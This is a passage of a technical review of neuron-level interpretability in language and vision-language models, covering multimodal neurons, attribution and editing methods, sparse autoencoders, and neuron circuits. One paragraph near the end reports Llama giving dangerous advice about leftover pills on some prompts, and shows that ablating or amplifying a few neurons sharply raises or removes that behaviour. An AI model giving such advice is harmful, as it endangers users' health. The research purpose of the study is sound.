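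It is also unclear what the neurons respond to. A neuron that helps with questions about Japan might respond to Japanese food, to styles of building or to Japanese names in the answer options. The measurements pool visual and text tokens, so they can't separate these cases. Sorting the neurons with Xu and colleagues' rule would be a first step. The paper is also inconsistent about where the neurons lie. Its introduction places them mainly in the middle and late layers, but its results for Qwen2.5-VL show concentrations in the first layer and in layers 6 to 8.

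### How specialised the neurons are

The studies agree that neurons respond to some kinds of input more than others, but disagree about how much the model depends on this specialisation. Huo and colleagues describe the representations inside the language model as highly generalised, because removing domain neurons changed little. Huang and colleagues consider 2% of neurons crucial for processing the modalities, while Zhao and colleagues conclude that models store cultural knowledge at least partly in small groups of neurons.

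Much of this disagreement comes from how researchers chose neurons. Huo and colleagues used an entropy rule, and such a rule also failed to find culture-specific neurons in models where ConAct succeeded. The small effects they found may reflect the rule more than the model. This evidence is only suggestive, because Zhao and colleagues used a modified version of the rule that first selects neurons by entropy and then keeps those most active for each culture. The second step favours neurons that are active on almost everything, which could explain why the resulting damage was so unspecific.

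The studies also disagree because they use different controls. MINER compares its chosen neurons with random ones, which shows that the chosen neurons are important. To show that they are specialised, a study must also measure the damage on inputs they supposedly don't serve. Of these three studies, only Zhao and colleagues report that comparison, and they found effects of about 4 to 6 points in two models and little effect in the third.

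Recent work pays more attention to neurons that serve several purposes. *From Heads to Neurons* (2026) found that neurons that matter for several tasks had more influence than those that matter for only one, particularly if they were also involved in answering questions about pictures. *Do LLMs and VLMs Share Neurons for Inference?* (2026) looks for neurons that are consistently active on inference tasks in both a text-only model and its vision-language counterpart. Neither paper rules out specialised neurons, but searching only for differences between labelled sets will tend to miss the shared ones.

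*Correct When Paired, Wrong When Split* (2026) uses a design that could separate the two kinds more cleanly. It prompts a model for the same piece of knowledge with text alone, with an image, and with both together. It selects the 50 to 1,000 neurons that contribute most in each version, then measures how much the three sets overlap. Because the knowledge stays the same, differences between the sets are less likely to come from subject matter, which Xu and colleagues' captioned photographs and MINER's separate benchmarks do not control for.

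## Tracing neurons from an image to the generated words

Xu and colleagues started from the input, sorting neurons by the tokens that activate them. Researchers can also start from the output, with a word the model wrote about an image, and look for the neurons that made that word more likely. They then use exemplars only to check whether those neurons respond to what the word names.

### A language model trained only on text

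Schwettmann, Chowdhury and colleagues (2023), in *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers*, ran such a search on a model that connects BEIT, an image encoder trained without text, to GPT-J, a language model trained only on text. A single linear layer converts BEIT's 196 patch vectors into visual tokens for GPT-J, and it is the only part trained on both images and text. GPT-J's weights stayed fixed, so any GPT-J neuron that helps to name an object in a picture must have acquired its weights from text.

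For each picture, they took the first noun $c$ in the model's caption and scored every neuron $k$ at every image patch $p$:

$$g_{k,c} = Z_p^k\,\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial Z_p^k}$$

Here $Z_p^k$ is the neuron's value at that patch before the nonlinear function, and $y^c$ is the model's score for the noun as the next token. Suppose the value is 4, and slightly increasing it raises the score of "horse" at a rate of 0.5 per unit. The neuron's attribution is then 4 × 0.5 = 2, an estimate of how much ablating the neuron would lower the score. The estimate is exact only if the score changes linearly with the neuron's value, but a single backward pass provides estimates for all neurons.

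The researchers then used vocabulary projection to list the ten tokens that each high-scoring neuron promotes most. Neuron 2019 in layer 14, for example, activates on horses and promotes "horses", "racing", "ponies" and "ridden". They call a neuron multimodal if it responds to something in an image and promotes related words. Unlike Goh and colleagues' definition, this one does not require the neuron to respond to the word when the model reads it.

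About half of the high-scoring neurons passed an interpretability filter, which required at least seven of the ten tokens to be English words of three letters or more. The filter doesn't check whether the words are related. To test whether the words suited the picture, the researchers used two automatic measures, CLIPScore, which compares a text with the image, and BERTScore, which compares the text with descriptions that people wrote.

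| Text | CLIPScore | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens from another image's neurons | 21.74 | 0.363 |
| Tokens from the image's own neurons | 23.43 | 0.385 |
| The model's caption | 23.62 | 0.525 |
| Nouns from human descriptions | 27.89 | 0.447 |

The first two rows give the fairest comparison and show a modest but real match. The near tie with captions on CLIPScore is less impressive because the neurons' figures are averages of maximum scores, while each image has only one caption.

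The lists for individual images can also include neurons that aren't specific to the image. Schwettmann and colleagues print the top 20 entries for seven randomly chosen images. Neuron 15864 in layer 9 appears in five of the seven lists, including those for a sports scene and a stretch of water, and the tokens it promotes include "lihood" and "Advertisements". It can't be translating a single visual concept, though it may help the model write nouns or captions in general.

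The researchers also ran two tests of what activates the neurons that passed the filter. For 12 kinds of object, the image areas where these neurons were most active matched the object more closely than those of random neurons from the same layers. For ten ImageNet classes, the researchers picked the 20 neurons that most often scored highly on training images of the class. On new images, these neurons were on average most active for their own class. The second result is more valuable because a neuron that activates on any prominent object would do well on the first test.

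### Removing the neurons

Ablating the 6,400 highest-scoring neurons for an image, about 1.4% of those in GPT-J, lowered the noun's probability by 80% on average. Ablating as many random neurons from the same layers hardly changed it. The score estimates how ablation would affect this noun, so the result mainly confirms that the estimate is sound. It doesn't show that the neurons are specific to the noun. Testing that would require measuring how ablating them affects captions of other images.

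The altered captions are informative about what remains. Schwettmann and colleagues give these examples:

| Neurons ablated | First image | Second image |
|---|---|---|
| None | a dog with a cat | a man and his horse |
| Top 50 | a dog and a cat | a man and his horse |
| Top 100 | a lion and a zebra | the soldiers on the road |
| Top 800 | a tiger and a tiger | the soldiers |
| Top 6,400 | a tiger | the soldiers |
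| Random 6,400 | a dog with a cat | a man and his horse |

For the first image, the model no longer named the particular animals but still wrote about animals. The general category therefore seems to reach the output through more neurons than the exact name does, or through other parts of the model, such as attention.

### Where image content becomes linguistic

Schwettmann and colleagues conclude that the translation from image to language happens inside GPT-J, not in the linear layer before it. If the linear layer did the translation, a patch showing a horse would enter GPT-J as something close to the token "horse". The researchers found the five tokens nearest to each converted patch. For one patch of a snowboarding picture, these were "nav", "GY", "+++", "done" and "Sets". Over 1,000 images, the nearest tokens matched the pictures no better than the nearest tokens of random vectors did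 (CLIPScores of 19.17 and 19.22).

The result rules out a word-by-word translation at the input, but the converted patches must still contain the image's content, since GPT-J has no other access to the picture. A nearest-token test can miss this content. Suppose "horse" has the vector (1, 0), "the" has (0, 1), and every visual token contains a constant (0, 5). A horse patch at (1, 5) is then closest to "the", although its first dimension distinguishes it from every other patch. A later layer could read that dimension directly, so the content might already be in a form GPT-J uses for words, with something else added.

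Most of the highest-scoring neurons were in layers 5 to 10 of GPT-J's 28, which suggests that the translation happens fairly early. However, the scoring method partly determines this result. It scores neurons at the image patches, where their output can affect the next word only if a later attention layer copies it to the end of the sequence. No attention layer follows the neurons in the last layer, so their attribution is always zero. Because it scores only the patches, the method also can't find neurons that convert image content into words after attention has moved that content to the end of the sequence. It could have found neurons in the first four layers, so their scarcity there is better evidence than their scarcity in late layers.

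### Scoring neurons where the word is written

Pan, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *Finding and Editing Multi-Modal Neurons in Pre-Trained Transformer*, measured neurons at the end of the sequence instead. Their score for neuron $j$ and token $t$ is the neuron's direct contribution at the last position before the model writes $t$:

$$s_{j,t} = a_j\,(u_t \cdot w_{\mathrm{out},j})$$

This score requires only the activation and the vocabulary projection, not a gradient. Like the projection, it leaves out indirect effects, so it favours late neurons, whereas the other score favours earlier ones. In LLaVA and InstructBLIP, the top neurons were mostly in the higher layers. The two papers don't necessarily disagree, since early neurons could add information about horses to a patch and late neurons could then turn it into the next word. The papers also studied different models.

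Pan and colleagues used pictures from Flickr to compare their score with two other ways of ranking neurons, activation at the last token and Schwettmann and colleagues' gradient score. For a photograph of a snow-covered church, the top LLaVA neuron by activation promoted punctuation marks and the numeral 1. The top neuron by gradient score promoted fragments such as "dex" and "igung", while the top neuron by Pan and colleagues' score promoted "church", "churches" and the German "Kirche".

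Over 1,000 images, they measured how closely the tokens that each method's top neurons promote resemble the noun in the caption. The columns give two automatic measures of similarity in meaning, both higher for closer matches:

| Method | LLaVA, BERTScore | LLaVA, BLEURT | InstructBLIP, BERTScore | InstructBLIP, BLEURT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 0.236 | 0.086 | 0.626 | 0.071 |
| Gradient score | 0.652 | 0.100 | 0.339 | 0.089 |
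| Direct contribution | 0.794 | 0.214 | 0.726 | 0.160 |

The comparison is close to circular. A neuron gets a high direct contribution score for "church" partly because its projection for "church" is high, and the test then checks whether the top tokens in its projection resemble "church". The other two methods don't select neurons this way. The table shows that the score finds neurons whose top tokens match the object, but it can't show that the other two methods chose neurons that matter less.

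The same objection applies to the specificity test. In LLaVA, top neurons scored an average of 2.333 for ten related concepts and 0.014 for ten random ones. But each neuron's related concepts were the tokens it promotes most, so any neuron with a clearly positive activation would have scored higher on them than on random concepts.

### Shuffling the patches

If these neurons respond to the church itself, the order in which its patches reach the language model should matter little. Pan and colleagues shuffled the visual tokens, identified the top neurons again, and measured the share that stayed the same. This share was higher for their score than for the gradient score in both models. They also took five pictures with the same noun and measured the share of the top 100 neurons that all five had in common. With their score, it was over 20% in LLaVA and mostly over 40% in InstructBLIP, compared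 with mostly under 10% and under 30% with the gradient score.

Some of this stability comes from the formula. The projection $u_t \cdot w_{\mathrm{out},j}$ is the same for every picture and every order of patches, so a neuron with a very high projection for "church" has an advantage each time. The gradient score has no constant part like this. The shuffling test also used only nouns that appeared in both the original caption and the one written after shuffling, so it left out the cases where shuffling changed what the model named.

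Shuffling the visual tokens is less disruptive than cutting up the photograph, because the image encoder has already processed the picture in its original order. Each patch's vector could therefore include information about its surroundings and original position. The test shows that the language model's neurons depend little on the order of the visual tokens, but not that the whole system ignores an object's position.

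### Changing the word without changing the scene

To test whether the neurons affect the output, Pan and colleagues added random noise to the output weights of the top five neurons for a noun. In one example, the original caption described a tree with many branches and leaves against a blue sky. Noise on the neurons for "leaves" produced a mostly fluent caption without that word, but noise on the neurons for "tree" produced gibberish. Noise on five random neurons did not change the caption.

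The random neurons are a weak control because the noise is multiplied by the neuron's activation before it enters the residual stream, and a randomly chosen neuron is usually almost inactive. A fairer comparison would have added noise to five equally active neurons with unrelated projections.

The editing experiment is more precise. To make the model write "cat" where it would have written "bird", the method takes the top neurons for "bird" and changes each one's output weights from $w$ to $w'$ by gradient descent on

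$$a\,(w' \cdot u_{\text{bird}} - w' \cdot u_{\text{cat}}) + \beta\,\lVert w' - w\rVert$$

The first term falls as the neuron contributes more to "cat" and less to "bird", and the second discourages large changes. In effect, the procedure adds a multiple of $u_{\text{cat}} - u_{\text{bird}}$ to the weights. Pan and colleagues calculated the edit from one photograph of a bird on a beach. The edited LLaVA also wrote "cat" for a different photograph of a bird, but its caption for a waterfall picture stayed the same. The neurons were therefore active for both birds, and either inactive or unimportant for the waterfall.

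After another edit, from "cat" to "clock", InstructBLIP described a photograph as "a white clock sleeping in a tree". The caption still included the cat's colour and behaviour, so editing these neurons changed the name but left the model's other information about the animal intact. In some captions the following words changed as well, as when an iPhone was "lying on a tree stump", probably because each word the model generates depends on the words before it. These are all single examples, with no success rate over a larger set of pictures.

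### Scoring neurons through attention heads

Both methods work with one token at a time. If a noun consists of several tokens, they use only the first. Neither has a natural target for a whole caption or a multi-word answer. HONES, the method introduced in *From Heads to Neurons*, builds a target vector $u_y$ from all the tokens of the correct answer $y$. It averages their output vectors and scales the result to length one. For captions, it gives rarer tokens more weight, because words such as "a" and "on" appear in nearly every caption. The average ignores word order, so "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" have the same target.

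The method also scores each neuron in relation to attention heads that matter for the task:

1. Replace one head's output with the average of the other heads in its layer, and measure how far the model's performance on the task falls. Repeat for every head and keep the most important ones, 30 in LLaVA-1.5-7B and 25 in Qwen2.5-VL-7B.
2. For each neuron, compute its direct contribution to the answer at the last token, $c_j = a_j\,(w_{\mathrm{out},j} \cdot u_y)$.
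3. Replace each important head $h$ in turn and compute the contribution again, $c_j^{(h)}$.
4. Average the drops over the examples and the heads:

$$I_j = \sum_h w_h\,\operatorname{mean}\big[\max(c_j - c_j^{(h)},\,0)\big]$$

The weight $w_h$ is the head's share of the total importance measured in step 1. Suppose two heads have weights of 0.75 and 0.25, and two neurons have these contributions:

| Neuron | Normal | First head replaced | Second head replaced | HONES score |
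|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 2.5 | 1.63 |
| 2 | 5.0 | 4.9 | 5.2 | 0.08 |

HONES ranks Neuron 1 above Neuron 2, even though Neuron 2 contributes more to the answer, because Neuron 1's contribution depends on what the two heads extract from the picture and the question. Neuron 2 would make its larger contribution whatever the heads extracted, so it may just promote common answers such as "yes".

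Replacing a head can't affect a neuron in an earlier layer during the same pass, so neurons in layers before all the important heads score zero. The top 1% of neurons were mainly in layers 10 to 20 and above layer 25. The paper interprets the middle layers as aligning the picture with text and the deeper ones as producing the answer, but the method could not have selected very early neurons unless some important heads were in even earlier layers.

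### Masking and scaling the selected neurons

The four tasks were answering questions about pictures, reading text in pictures, captioning, and matching pictures to texts (retrieval). All used the same 12,000 COCO images, so differences between tasks don't come from different subject matter. The researchers found the neurons with 7,000 images and tested them on 3,000 others. Masking the top 1% lowered performance by these percentages of its original value:

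| Neurons chosen by | LLaVA, questions | LLaVA, captions | LLaVA, retrieval | Qwen, questions | Qwen, captions | Qwen, retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.9 | 2.3 | 0.1 | 2.5 | 3.3 | 0.2 |
| Frequency of activation | 11.3 | 8.7 | 0.5 | 5.0 | 14.5 | 0.2 |
| Average activation | 6.8 | 11.9 | 1.4 | 22.1 | 9.9 | 0.7 |
| HONES without heads | 10.2 | 6.2 | 0.4 | 11.0 | 10.5 | 2.6 |
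| HONES with random heads | 9.7 | 10.0 | 1.5 | 13.0 | 18.0 | 3.8 |
| HONES | 27.3 | 19.8 | 7.4 | 36.5 | 24.8 | 5.4 |

HONES chose the most damaging neurons on every task. For reading text, its figures were 19.0% in LLaVA and 21.0% in Qwen. Each rival activation ranking has the same figure in both models on that task, such as 15.50 for average activation. This is probably an error in the published table, so the comparison is more reliable on the other three tasks.

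The variant without heads did no better overall than the activation rankings. This matters for judging Pan and colleagues' approach, which also relies on direct contributions, because choosing neurons that point towards the right answer does not by itself find those that the model depends on most. HONES had a smaller lead over other methods based on the output or on interventions. On questions about pictures, the best of these was QRNCA, a gradient-based method, which caused drops of 20.8% in LLaVA and 24.5% in Qwen.

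The researchers also tried to improve the models by scaling activations. They kept the original weights fixed and learned one multiplier for each neuron in the group that had the most influence on a task, with a penalty for moving far from the model's original predictions. Accuracy on questions rose from 65.2% to 67.3% in LLaVA and from 67.5% to 69.1% in Qwen. Learning multipliers for random neurons instead gave 65.3% in LLaVA and 67.6% in Qwen.

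Choosing one multiplier for the whole group, instead of one for each neuron, produced about two-thirds of these gains in LLaVA and a little over a third in Qwen, averaged over the four tasks. Without further training, the individually learned multipliers also raised LLaVA's accuracy on GQA, a different set of questions, from 61.0% to 61.6%, so the choice of neurons carries over to new data, but the effect is small.

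### Why activation and attribution select different neurons

An activation search ranks neurons by how strongly they respond, and attribution ranks them by their estimated effect on a particular output. The rankings agree when strongly active neurons also point towards the word in question. These four hypothetical neurons, measured as the model is about to write "horse", show how they can differ:

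| Neuron | Activation | Projection for "horse" | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| B | 8 | −0.5 | −4.0 |
| C | 2 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| D | −3 | −1.2 | 3.6 |

Ranking by activation puts neurons A and B first. A has little direct effect on the word, though later layers may use its output, and B makes the word less likely. If we rank by contribution instead, D and C come first. D is a gated neuron with a negative activation, so a search for high activations would miss it.

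Where a neuron's activation is measured can matter as much as the formula used to score it. A neuron may respond strongly to the patches that show a horse and be inactive at the last token, or the reverse. Searches over visual tokens, such as Xu and colleagues', find the first kind, and Pan and colleagues' score finds the second. Some neurons are active in both places. In one LLaVA example, the neurons chosen for a noun at the last token were also most active on the part of the photograph that showed the named object.

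As in CLIP, later attention may not use what a strongly active neuron writes. *From Heads to Neurons* raises this problem for activation rankings. A gradient from the output would give such a neuron a low score, but direct contribution could score it too high, as an activation search could.

### Neurons shared with a text-only model

GPT-J's weights stayed fixed when it was given images, but most vision-language models undergo further training. *Do LLMs and VLMs Share Neurons for Inference?* examines how many of the neurons a language model uses for multi-step problems are still used after that training. It compares vision-language models with text-only models trained for reasoning or mathematics, for example Qwen2.5-VL-7B with Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

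In this study, a neuron is any row or column of a weight matrix, including those in attention. A neuron is "activated" if removing it changes its layer's output by more than a threshold, so the measure is closer to ablation than to activation in the usual sense. Neurons were selected only if they passed the threshold on every problem in a set. The problems were written arithmetic for the text-only models and geometry with diagrams for the vision-language models.

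The two Qwen models shared 4,703 of the 6,312 units selected in either, or 74.5%. For four other pairs, the share was between 48.0% and 71.5%. Two random sets of this size would hardly overlap in models with hundreds of thousands of units, so the result isn't due to chance. But most of the shared units were in the matrices that compute attention keys, so this is weak evidence about feed-forward neurons.

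Much of the overlap could be explained by the fact that the models in each pair descend from related language models. Neurons are numbered arbitrarily in independently trained networks, so unit 500 in one would not be expected to correspond to unit 500 in another. Matching units by number makes sense only because of the models' shared origin. If later training changed the weights only moderately, the same units would remain influential for almost any task. The study did not measure the overlap on ordinary text or simple captions, so it does not show whether the overlap is specific to multi-step problems.

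The ablation results suggest that the shared units are not specific to inference, contrary to the paper's claim. Removing them reduced scores to zero on every benchmark in all three vision-language models tested, including on POPE, which consists of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in a picture and normally requires no multi-step reasoning. Zero is below chance on such questions, which suggests that the models had stopped giving usable answers, as with Qwen2-Audio after MINER's ablations. Removing equal numbers of random units lowered Qwen2.5-VL-7B's POPE score only from 86.2 to 75.9, so the shared units are clearly essential to the model.

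The researchers also amplified single units and identified the tokens the model then produced most often. By this measure, 96.3% of the units in Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 80.4% in Qwen2.5-VL-7B were related to mathematics. But the prompts were mathematics problems, so mathematical tokens would have been common anyway, and the paper reports no figure for units outside the shared set.

The study moved the weights of the vision-language model's shared units part of the way towards their values in the text-only model, using a simplified version of the difference between the two. This raised Qwen2.5-VL-3B's score on ScienceQA, a set of science questions, from 52.5 to 75.1, but three of the other four models changed by less than one point. The alternative merging methods in the comparison also changed only the shared units. Transferring the weights of the same number of other units would have shown whether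 the choice of units mattered. A better test of shared function would give the text-only model a problem as text and the vision-language model the same problem as a picture, then copy a unit's activation from the first model into the second. If the unit has the same function in both, this should change the second model's answer in a predictable way.

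## Neurons compared with learned features as the unit to interpret

Polysemantic neurons are hard to describe, so researchers also look for directions that combine several neurons and each represent a single feature. They find these directions mainly with sparse autoencoders (SAEs).

### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE is a small network that researchers train on the activations of a larger model, whose own weights stay fixed. Its encoder converts an activation vector $x$ into a much longer list of numbers $z$, most of them zero. Its decoder then tries to rebuild $x$ from the list:

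$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(x - b) + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,z + b$$

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. Each number in $z$ is the activation of one SAE feature, and the matching column of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ is the direction that the feature adds to the reconstruction. In the original design, training minimises

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|$$

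The first term penalises poor reconstruction, and the second penalises using many features at once. A common later design, TopK, replaces the second term with a rule that keeps the $k$ largest activations and sets the rest to zero.

The two-neuron layer that represents three features with the directions (0.5, 0.87), (0.5, −0.87) and (−1, 0) shows why this can help. Suppose an SAE uses these directions as its encoder and decoder weights, without the constants $b$ and $b_{\mathrm{enc}}$. When only the first feature is present, $x$ is (0.5, 0.87), and its products with the three directions are about 1, −0.5 and −0.5. ReLU sets the negative values to zero, so $z$ is (1, 0, 0). When only the second feature is present, $z$ is (0, 1, 0). The first neuron's activation is 0.5 in both cases, but a different entry of $z$ is active in each.

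The SAE training objective doesn't refer to human concepts. As Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) argue in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, an SAE can reconstruct activations from a few features at a time even if those features mean nothing to people. Someone still has to find out what each feature responds to.

### Neurons and features under the same test

Researchers describe SAE features with the procedure they developed for neurons. Paulo and colleagues ran 10 million tokens of web text through two open models and their SAEs. Llama 3.1 70B Instruct then wrote a description of each feature from 40 excerpts of 32 tokens each, with the activating tokens marked. As with neurons, the choice of excerpts mattered. Descriptions based on the strongest activations had a median fuzzing score of 0.73, compared with 0.77 for descriptions based on excerpts from the whole activation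 range.

The large number of features makes the search harder. In an SAE with 131,000 features for Gemma 2 9B, about 30% of the features activated no more than 200 times in the 10 million tokens, and 15% never activated. This was partly because the passages were only 256 tokens long. With passages of 1,024 tokens, the length used in training, only 5% never activated.

Paulo and colleagues also described and scored the neurons of both models in the same way. To make the neurons sparser, they counted a neuron as active only if it was among the 32 or 256 most active on a token. The table gives median scores, and guessing would score about 0.5:

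| Unit | Gemma 2 9B, fuzzing | Gemma 2 9B, detection | Llama 3.1 8B, fuzzing | Llama 3.1 8B, detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE features, residual stream | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| SAE features, feed-forward output | – | – | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Neurons, top 32 per token | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Neurons, top 256 per token | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.53 |

The gap is large, with Llama's neurons scoring about the same as the features of an SAE with random weights (0.55 and 0.54). But the test suits features better than neurons. It samples activating excerpts equally from every tenth of the activation range, so weak activations count as much as strong ones. It also treats each unit as on or off. Even under the top-32 rule, the average Llama neuron is active on about 0.2% of tokens, compared with about 0.02% or less for the average feature in the Llama SAEs. A unit that activates on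 less text may be easier to summarise, and neurons did score slightly higher under the stricter rule.

Llama's neurons may still have patterns despite these scores. Most of Transluce's descriptions of neurons in the instruction-tuned version of the model passed Gur-Arieh and colleagues' input test, although that test is much easier. Overall, feature descriptions predict when a feature is active much better than neuron descriptions predict when a neuron is active.

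### Circuits made of neurons

A researcher may instead want to know which parts of a model produced a particular output. A circuit is a small set of units and the connections between them that together account for some behaviour. Most recent work on circuits used SAE features or similar learned units, on the assumption that a circuit of neurons would be far too large. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* and concluded that feed-forward neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE features. "Sparse" here means that a few units are enough to reproduce the behaviour, whether or not each unit has a clear meaning.

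Their main test was subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. After "The secretaries near the cars", the model should prefer "have" to "has". Each sentence is paired with a version whose subject is singular instead of plural, or the reverse. For each of four sentence patterns, they used 300 pairs to select units and tested the resulting circuit on 40 other pairs.

Let $m$ be the score of the correct verb minus the score of the wrong one, averaged over the test sentences. To test a circuit $C$, they fixed every unit outside it at its average activation and computed

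$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $M$ is the intact model and $\varnothing$ is the model with every unit fixed at its average. Completeness uses the same formula, but with the circuit's units fixed and the rest intact. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. Suppose $m$ is 5 for the intact model, 1 with everything fixed, 4.6 with only the circuit working and 1.2 with only the circuit fixed. Faithfulness is then 3.6/4, or 0.9, and completeness is 0.2/4, or 0.05.

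One of two choices that made neurons competitive with learned features was to measure activations inside the feed-forward block, before the output weights combine them. Earlier comparisons used the entries of the block's output vector. As with the entries of BERT's final vector, no nonlinear function aligns these with features. Circuits of activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits of output entries with similar performance.

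The other choice was the attribution method, which estimates how much each unit contributes to $m$. The usual method, Integrated Gradients, averages the gradient over several points between the unit's activations on the two sentences of a pair, and Arora and colleagues used ten. By that method, neurons were still somewhat less sparse than SAE features. They then switched to RelP, which needs only one gradient calculation:

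$$\text{attribution} = (a - a')\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial a}$$

Here $a$ and $a'$ are the unit's activations on the original sentence and its partner. The formula resembles the gradient score that Schwettmann and colleagues used on images, but RelP calculates the gradient in a simplified version of the model. RelP treats the attention weights, the divisor in each normalisation and the sigmoid part of Swish as constants. It also halves the gradient wherever a gated neuron multiplies its two inputs, because otherwise the activation would be counted twice. For example, if the inputs are 3 and 2, the activation is 6, leaving out the sigmoid, but multiplying each input by its unhalved gradient and adding the results gives 3 × 2 + 2 × 3 = 12.

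With RelP, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, counting a neuron separately at each token position. Llama has 458,752 neurons per position. The circuits were about as small as those made of SAE features. All these tests ran on the original model, so the simplifications affected only which neurons were chosen. Neurons also did well when selected without the partner sentences, which matters because most real text has no natural partner.

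The evidence is weaker beyond this setting. In Gemma 2 2B and 9B, activations again needed much smaller circuits than outputs, but Arora and colleagues describe activations only as approaching or competitive with SAE features. On a separate benchmark that attributes behaviour to whole attention heads and feed-forward blocks, RelP and a simpler gradient method had the same average error, 0.08. Agreement in short template sentences is an easy case because the circuit only has to carry the difference between singular and plural.

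### From a small circuit to a readable one

Two hundred neurons are a small fraction of a model, but still a lot for a person to interpret. Keeping faithfulness above 80% also took about 100,000 connections between neurons. Arora and colleagues name circuit size as a main limitation and call for ways to group neurons and for better descriptions.

In their case study, the researchers traced how Llama 3.1 8B Instruct answers "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", which requires it to get from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. The trace produced 257 neurons. The researchers picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions in Transluce's database and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". An earlier study of a different model had found similar groups using learned features. When the researchers multiplied a group's activations by a chosen factor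 between −4 and 4, the model's top answer changed for five of the six groups. For example, suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states.

One neuron in layer 23 had a description about the word "is" in statements about state capitals. Changing this neuron's activation alone switched the top answer from the capital to the state in most of 50 questions about state capitals. In the audit of GPT-2 XL, by contrast, swapping a single neuron's activation never changed an answer, although the two experiments intervened in different ways.

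The case study relied on a good deal of human selection. The researchers chose the 23 neurons, less than a tenth of those traced, because the neurons' descriptions made sense. They had also removed 12 neurons that were active on every dataset and at many positions, because these seemed to carry no information specific to the task. If the model needs those 12 neurons to produce its answer, a complete account of the answer would have to include them.

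Other neurons in these circuits had descriptions that didn't mention their role. In a study of 10,000 addition problems, the researchers found neurons whose contribution depended on the last digit of the sum. One was strongly associated with sums ending in 7, but its description was about years such as 2017 and 1797 in texts on American presidents. Both years end in 7, but a search of the descriptions for "arithmetic" would have missed the neuron. In the agreement circuit, a neuron that responds to plural nouns in several languages had the description "words indicating qualities or categories".

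### Describing groups of neurons with ADAG

A follow-up automates both the grouping and the descriptions. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, describe what each neuron does in the circuit instead of what activates it in a large corpus. Their method, ADAG, records two things for each neuron on each prompt:

- its input attribution, an estimate of how much each token in the prompt contributed to the neuron's activation
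- its output contribution, an estimate of how much the neuron raised or lowered the score of each likely next token.

Both take other positions into account. For the hypothetical football neuron that peaks on "left", input attribution should point to "striker" and "penalty", while ordinary highlighting marks only "left". To check how common this is, Arora and colleagues sampled 128 neurons from each layer of Llama and traced each neuron's 20 strongest positive and 20 strongest negative activations. The eight preceding tokens accounted well for the activations only in the first three layers.

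ADAG then groups neurons that have both similar inputs and similar outputs. If $p$ is the similarity of two neurons' input attributions on a prompt and $q$ the similarity of their output contributions, with negative values set to zero, their combined similarity is

$$\frac{2pq}{p + q}$$

ADAG averages this similarity over the prompts where both neurons appear. If two neurons respond to the same words but one promotes "Austin" and the other suppresses it, $q$ is zero and so is the combined similarity. A plain average of an input similarity of 0.9 and an output similarity of 0 would be 0.45, which might place the neurons in one group, where their effects would partly cancel. With 16 groups, 0.1% of neuron pairs within a group had completely opposite effects, compared with 14.4% for a standard clustering method. The groups still aren't sharply separated. Their silhouette score, which is 1 for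 fully distinct groups and near 0 for overlapping ones, was 0.07 with 16 groups and 0.19 with 64.

Language models use the explain-and-simulate method to write and score two descriptions of each group, one of its inputs and one of its outputs. An expert also described the eight hand-made groups in the researchers' version of the Texas circuit, using the same information. The expert's input descriptions had an average simulation score of 0.779, and the models' had 0.774. The models' output descriptions scored higher than the expert's, at 0.812 compared with 0.648. But each model score is the best of 20 attempts, and people had already grouped the neurons.

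ADAG, run end to end on the questions about capitals, sorted the neurons into 64 groups. Llama normally gave "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. Setting the group "Dallas Texas" to zero reduced this to 52.7% and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. Setting the group "capital city first token" to zero made "Texas" the top answer. Most other groups had little effect when ablated alone.

The researchers also examined a prompt that led Llama, in 28% of 50 attempts, to give dangerous advice about taking leftover pills. Ablating 13 neurons that respond to the word "pills" raised the rate to 88%, and doubling the activations of 23 neurons that respond to the word "ridiculous" raised it to 90%. So a small set of neurons can strongly affect whether the model behaves safely, at least on this prompt.

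Ablating a third group, labelled "urgent medication reminders", reduced the rate to zero. The researchers suspect that this group handles instruction-following in general. ADAG bases its descriptions on the prompts under study, and here they were all variations on one request about medication. A label may therefore reflect the topic of the prompts more than what the neurons do elsewhere.

### The case for each unit

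Neurons are already part of the model, while SAEs need separate training for each layer. SAEs may also need retraining whenever the model changes, so using them to study a model throughout its training can take a lot of compute. Tracing a circuit with SAEs also requires enough memory to load them alongside the model.

SAE features also miss part of the model's computation, the reconstruction error, which is the difference between $x$ and $\hat{x}$. When Arora and colleagues built circuits from SAE features, they followed earlier work and allowed this error to count as a unit. A circuit can then be accurate partly because it includes a component that nobody can describe. Neurons leave no such error, because their weighted sum, plus any bias, is exactly the output of the feed-forward block.

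Neurons and learned features are both incomplete as units. Feed-forward neurons leave out attention, while an SAE on the residual stream includes what attention has added to the stream. But an SAE learns only from its training data, and it may split one concept across several features or let a specific feature absorb cases that belong to a general one. For example, a feature for animals might stay inactive on dogs because a separate feature covers them, so a reader who trusted the label "animals" would wrongly expect the feature to activate on dogs.

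Paulo and colleagues' comparison suggests that features are clearer than neurons and therefore better for finding units with short, fairly reliable descriptions. Neurons seem a reasonable starting point for finding what caused a particular output, since they need no extra training and leave no reconstruction error. Arora and colleagues ask only that new SAE methods include neurons as a baseline, a modest request given how few earlier circuit studies did so.

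### Features of a vision-language model

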